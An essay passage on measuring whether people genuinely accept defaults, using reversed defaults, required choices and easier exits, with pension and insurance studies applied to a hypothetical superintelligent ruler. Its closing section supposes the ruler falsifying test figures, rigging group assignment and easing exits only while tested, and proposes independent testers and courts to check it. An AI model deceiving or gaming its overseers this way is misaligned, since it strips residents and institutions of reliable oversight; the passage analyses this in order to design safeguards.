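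All of these results compare defaults that are equally hard to leave. A ruler that also controls how hard it is to leave can get a low opt-out rate for almost any default. People stay if leaving would gain them £50 but cost £60, and they also stay if it would gain them £5,000 but cost £6,000.

Opposite defaults can both look popular, even when neither option is harder to choose. Sunstein and Thaler describe how New Jersey drivers got a cheap insurance policy without the right to sue by default, and could pay a higher premium to add that right. Pennsylvania drivers got the full right to sue by default, and could give it up for a lower premium. About 20% of New Jersey drivers bought the right, and 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. Officials in either state could have said that at least three-quarters of drivers accepted the default.

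### Reversing the default

Comparing people's choices under the two defaults is more informative than looking at choices under either one alone. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much an observer can learn this way, even if each person faces only one default.

Suppose a lottery gives half the residents health plan A and the other half plan B, and anyone may switch. When A is the default, 90% end up with A. When B is the default, 30% do. If nobody acts perversely, by taking a plan only when it isn't the default, the residents divide into three groups:

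- 30% always choose A, since they take it even when they have to leave B;
- 10% always choose B, since they leave A to get it;
- 60% keep whichever plan the lottery gave them.

The 40% in the first two groups are *steady choosers*, whose choice doesn't depend on the default. Of these, 30 in 40, or 75%, prefer A. In general, if a share *a* of people take A when it is the default and a share *b* take it when it isn't, the share of steady choosers who prefer A is

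*b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*).

The numbers match Sunstein and Thaler's organ-donor example. With two options, the default that fewest people leave is the one that most steady choosers prefer, so Sunstein and Thaler's rule doesn't depend on the 60% who follow the default. If drivers in the two states were otherwise alike, the formula implies that 20/(20 + 25), or 44%, of steady choosers wanted the right to sue, although three-quarters of Pennsylvanians kept it.

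The calculation assumes that the two groups are alike, which a lottery takes care of, and that the default does not change what people want. It also assumes that steady choosers want what they choose. A resident who wrongly believes that plan B's doctors are dangerous will take A under either default, and the test will count her mistake as a preference.

Assuming that nobody acts perversely would be risky if some people distrust the ruler. If 10% of residents reject whatever the system assigns them, on principle, the same results would mean that 20% always choose A, nobody always chooses B, and 70% follow the default. An observer who ignored these residents would mistake their distrust for a preference for one of the plans.

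Even if all of the assumptions hold, the 75% describes only the steady choosers. The share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on what the followers want, and they may well want something different from the steady choosers. If A's supporters care a great deal and B's only mildly, A's supporters will take the trouble to switch but most of B's will not, so most followers would prefer B.

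Goldin and Reck apply the method to the American company where automatic enrolment raised pension membership from 49% to 86%. About 63% of employees were steady choosers, and 78% of those wanted to be in the plan. Estimating what the followers wanted took further assumptions. If followers had the same wishes as steady choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, 71% wanted to join. If followers instead had less at stake than steady choosers in the same group, only 56% did. On either estimate, most followers were better off in the plan, but a sizeable minority were in it only because of the default.

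The results also depend on when researchers measure acceptance. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) describes three firms where automatic enrolment kept membership above 85% however long people had worked there. Without it, membership was between 26% and 43% after six months and between 57% and 69% after three years. Many people who seemed to accept the default of not enrolling at six months had chosen to enrol by the third year. A test of a health plan should therefore run for years, though a resident harmed by the wrong plan may not be able to wait that long.

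Some people may keep a superintelligence's default because they sensibly treat it as expert advice. Telling them that a lottery assigned the default would remove this reason. If far fewer people kept a plan when they knew it was assigned by chance than when they thought the system had chosen it for them, the difference would roughly measure how many were relying on the system's judgement.

### Requiring an answer

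Another way to learn what followers want is to ask them. A large American financial company did this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. There was no penalty for not returning it, but only 5% of them ignored it, probably because it came with other, legally required forms. The company then moved to a telephone system, and people who didn't call weren't enrolled.

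*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, compared employees hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to say whether they wanted to join the plan, with those hired in the same months of 1998, who had to call to join. Three months after starting, 69% of those who had to answer were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call. Of every 100 employees who had to call, 59 appeared to accept not being in the plan, but about 28 of those 59, nearly half, would have joined if the company had made them answer.

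The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. Most of the people who would have said yes had been putting it off, and they eventually enrolled. Joining a pension late is still useful, though they lost years of employer contributions. Delay does more harm when the decision is whether to move near a dying parent, who may die before the person acts.

This was not a randomised experiment. When the company introduced the telephone system, it also changed other features of the plan, for instance by letting employees borrow from their savings. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made joining more attractive. If so, the true effect of requiring an answer was larger. They can't separate that effect from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone call. Employees who said no in 1997 also expected to wait until January for another chance, which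 could have hurried some into joining. But that would have brought their decisions forward by only a few months, whereas the other group took about 30 months to reach the same level of membership.

An answer given with little thought is weak evidence of what a person wants. Employees who had to answer within 30 days didn't choose more erratic savings rates than other employees, which suggests that the deadline did little harm. Carroll and colleagues still expect required answers to work badly when people know too little about the subject, and think a default is probably better for choosing investments. A resident who had to pick a cancer treatment by Friday might tick the first box. She should also be able to answer that she wants the system to decide, since that is a real choice too.

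### Making it easier for some people to leave

The most direct test for obstruction is to remove some of the friction for a random group and see whether more of them opt out. Nouwens and colleagues did much the same with consent banners and found that a good deal of the consent came from requiring one extra click to refuse.

Combining this test with a reversed default also gives some idea of what people wanted when the friction kept them from switching. Goldin and Reck propose this method and suggest, for example, changing the number of forms. In the earlier example, suppose switching between plans A and B takes ten forms, and a second lottery lets half of each group switch with one sentence instead.

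| To switch plans | Take A when A is the default | Take A when B is the default | Always choose A | Always choose B | Follow the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forms | 90% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| One sentence | 70% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

When opting out becomes easier, 25 of every 100 residents change from followers to steady choosers. Of these 25, whom the forms had held back, 5 choose A and 20 choose B. The share of steady choosers who prefer A falls from 75% to 54%, so Plan A's popularity was largely a result of the paperwork.

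If no more people leave when the exit gets easier, that doesn't prove everyone is content. Procrastinators may not respond until the effort falls below a certain point, so a small reduction could have no effect. People who don't know about the exit won't use it either. The test is more convincing if the designer makes the exit procedure as short as possible and also asks some people a direct question. A rise in departures can also mislead. American bank customers who left the protective overdraft default often misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

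### How low is low enough?

These experiments can measure how many people a given amount of friction holds back, but someone still has to decide how much friction is acceptable. Sunstein and Thaler's mildest form of paternalism, with an exit that is "costless or nearly costless", suggests a limit of little or no effort. Another possible limit is friction that is small compared with what is at stake. The friction experiment suggests a third, the point at which reducing friction further wouldn't change who leaves. Philosophers who write about consent and domination care more about whether people would have an acceptable life after leaving, or whether the ruler could close the exit.

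| Possible standard | Savings rate | Health plan | Place to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort at all | Nearly achievable with one word | Unsafe unless the system checks who is asking | Impossible, since moving takes effort even with free transport |
| Small compared with the stakes | A few minutes, if the wrong rate costs £300 a year | An afternoon, if the wrong plan could damage her health | Several days of work, but not a year's wait if her father is dying |
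| Lowering it further changes nothing | Hard to meet without regular reminders or questions, because people put it off | Uncertain, because healthy people may not think about their plan | May be met even with many forms, because people who badly want to move persist |
| An acceptable life after leaving | Met if she keeps her money and can still afford to live | Met if she can get competent care elsewhere | Met if there is a decent home where she wants to go |
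| An exit the ruler cannot close | Savings that the ruler can't freeze | Doctors and medicines outside the ruler's control | A home that the ruler can't take, and a court that can stop it from trying |

A test that requires opting out to take no effort can be too strict or too lenient. It would rule out a two-minute identity check that stops a malicious neighbour from cancelling a resident's health cover. It would also pass a ruler who lets the resident cancel with a word when no other doctor exists.

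Comparing the cost of opting out with the stakes seems more reasonable, but the result can conflict with how people behave. The woman who never got round to a $20 task was losing $730 a year, so the cost was small relative to the stakes, but it still stopped her. The daughter with the ill father, by contrast, might complete all forty forms because she cares so much, and so might everyone else who badly wants to move. Removing the forms would then not change who leaves, but the ruler would still have taken weeks of their lives for no good reason.

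This conflict arises because residents can defer to the ruler and the ruler can defer to residents. To find out whether residents accept a default, we need to know whether making it easier to opt out would change who stays. We can judge the ruler's respect for people who refuse by what it makes them go through. The procrastinator's silence is poor evidence of acceptance even under a respectful ruler, and the daughter's neighbours may be content under a ruler that treats her badly.

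The last two standards can also conflict. A ruler can give people who leave its health plan an excellent life by continuing to supply its cures, but they will then depend on a supply it could cut off. Independent doctors would be harder for the ruler to take away, but they would probably be much worse at medicine. Residents would be safest if they could use the ruler's cures while a clinic outside its control kept enough staff and medicine to treat them without those cures. Such a clinic would be expensive and would seem wasteful most of the time.

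The right combination depends on the default. For a savings rate, a short procedure and a question every year or two would deal with most of the problem, provided people could access their money. For a health plan or a home, cutting another minute from the procedure matters much less than whether a tolerable alternative exists and will still exist next year. Experiments on opt-out rates can't show whether the alternative will last, because people leave at the same rate whether or not the ruler could close the exit tomorrow.

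### Who could run the tests

An employer that wants to choose a good default can run these experiments itself. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell recommend trying out a required choice first to learn what workers want. Outside researchers usually need the designer's cooperation or someone else's records. Both pension comparisons above used data from Hewitt, an American benefits company.

A superintelligent ruler might hold all the records, draw the lots that assign residents to groups, and count the results. It could report false figures. It could also report true ones after putting contented residents in the group with the easy exit, or after adjusting how hard it is for each person to opt out. Even an honest ruler would have trouble proving its honesty, since residents would see the same report either way.

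Independent testers would therefore have to do some of the work by hand. They could assign residents to procedures by rolling dice in public, tell each resident which procedure she was entitled to, and ask her in person what happened. They should include people who really want to leave, because someone who is only pretending may get an easier procedure. A small sample is enough if the friction has a large effect. If 10 of 100 residents leave under the ordinary procedure and 30 of 100 under the easy one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But reliably telling an opt-out rate of 2% from one of 2.5% would take about 14,000 people in each group.

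The superintelligence could make opting out easier only during the experiment, and counting the results carefully wouldn't prevent this. Hiding the experiment from a system that observes everyone is probably impossible. Continuous testing would help, because the superintelligence would then have to keep opting out easy all the time.

The testers would also need some power over the ruler. To reverse a default, they would have to make the ruler assign plan B to people for whom it would have chosen plan A. The ruler may consider this harmful, sometimes rightly. If it can refuse, the test happens only with its permission. A court or an elected body would need the power to order the test, publish the results and change the procedure afterwards, even if the ruler objected. Residents would need such an independent institution anyway, to stop the ruler from taking away the option to exit.
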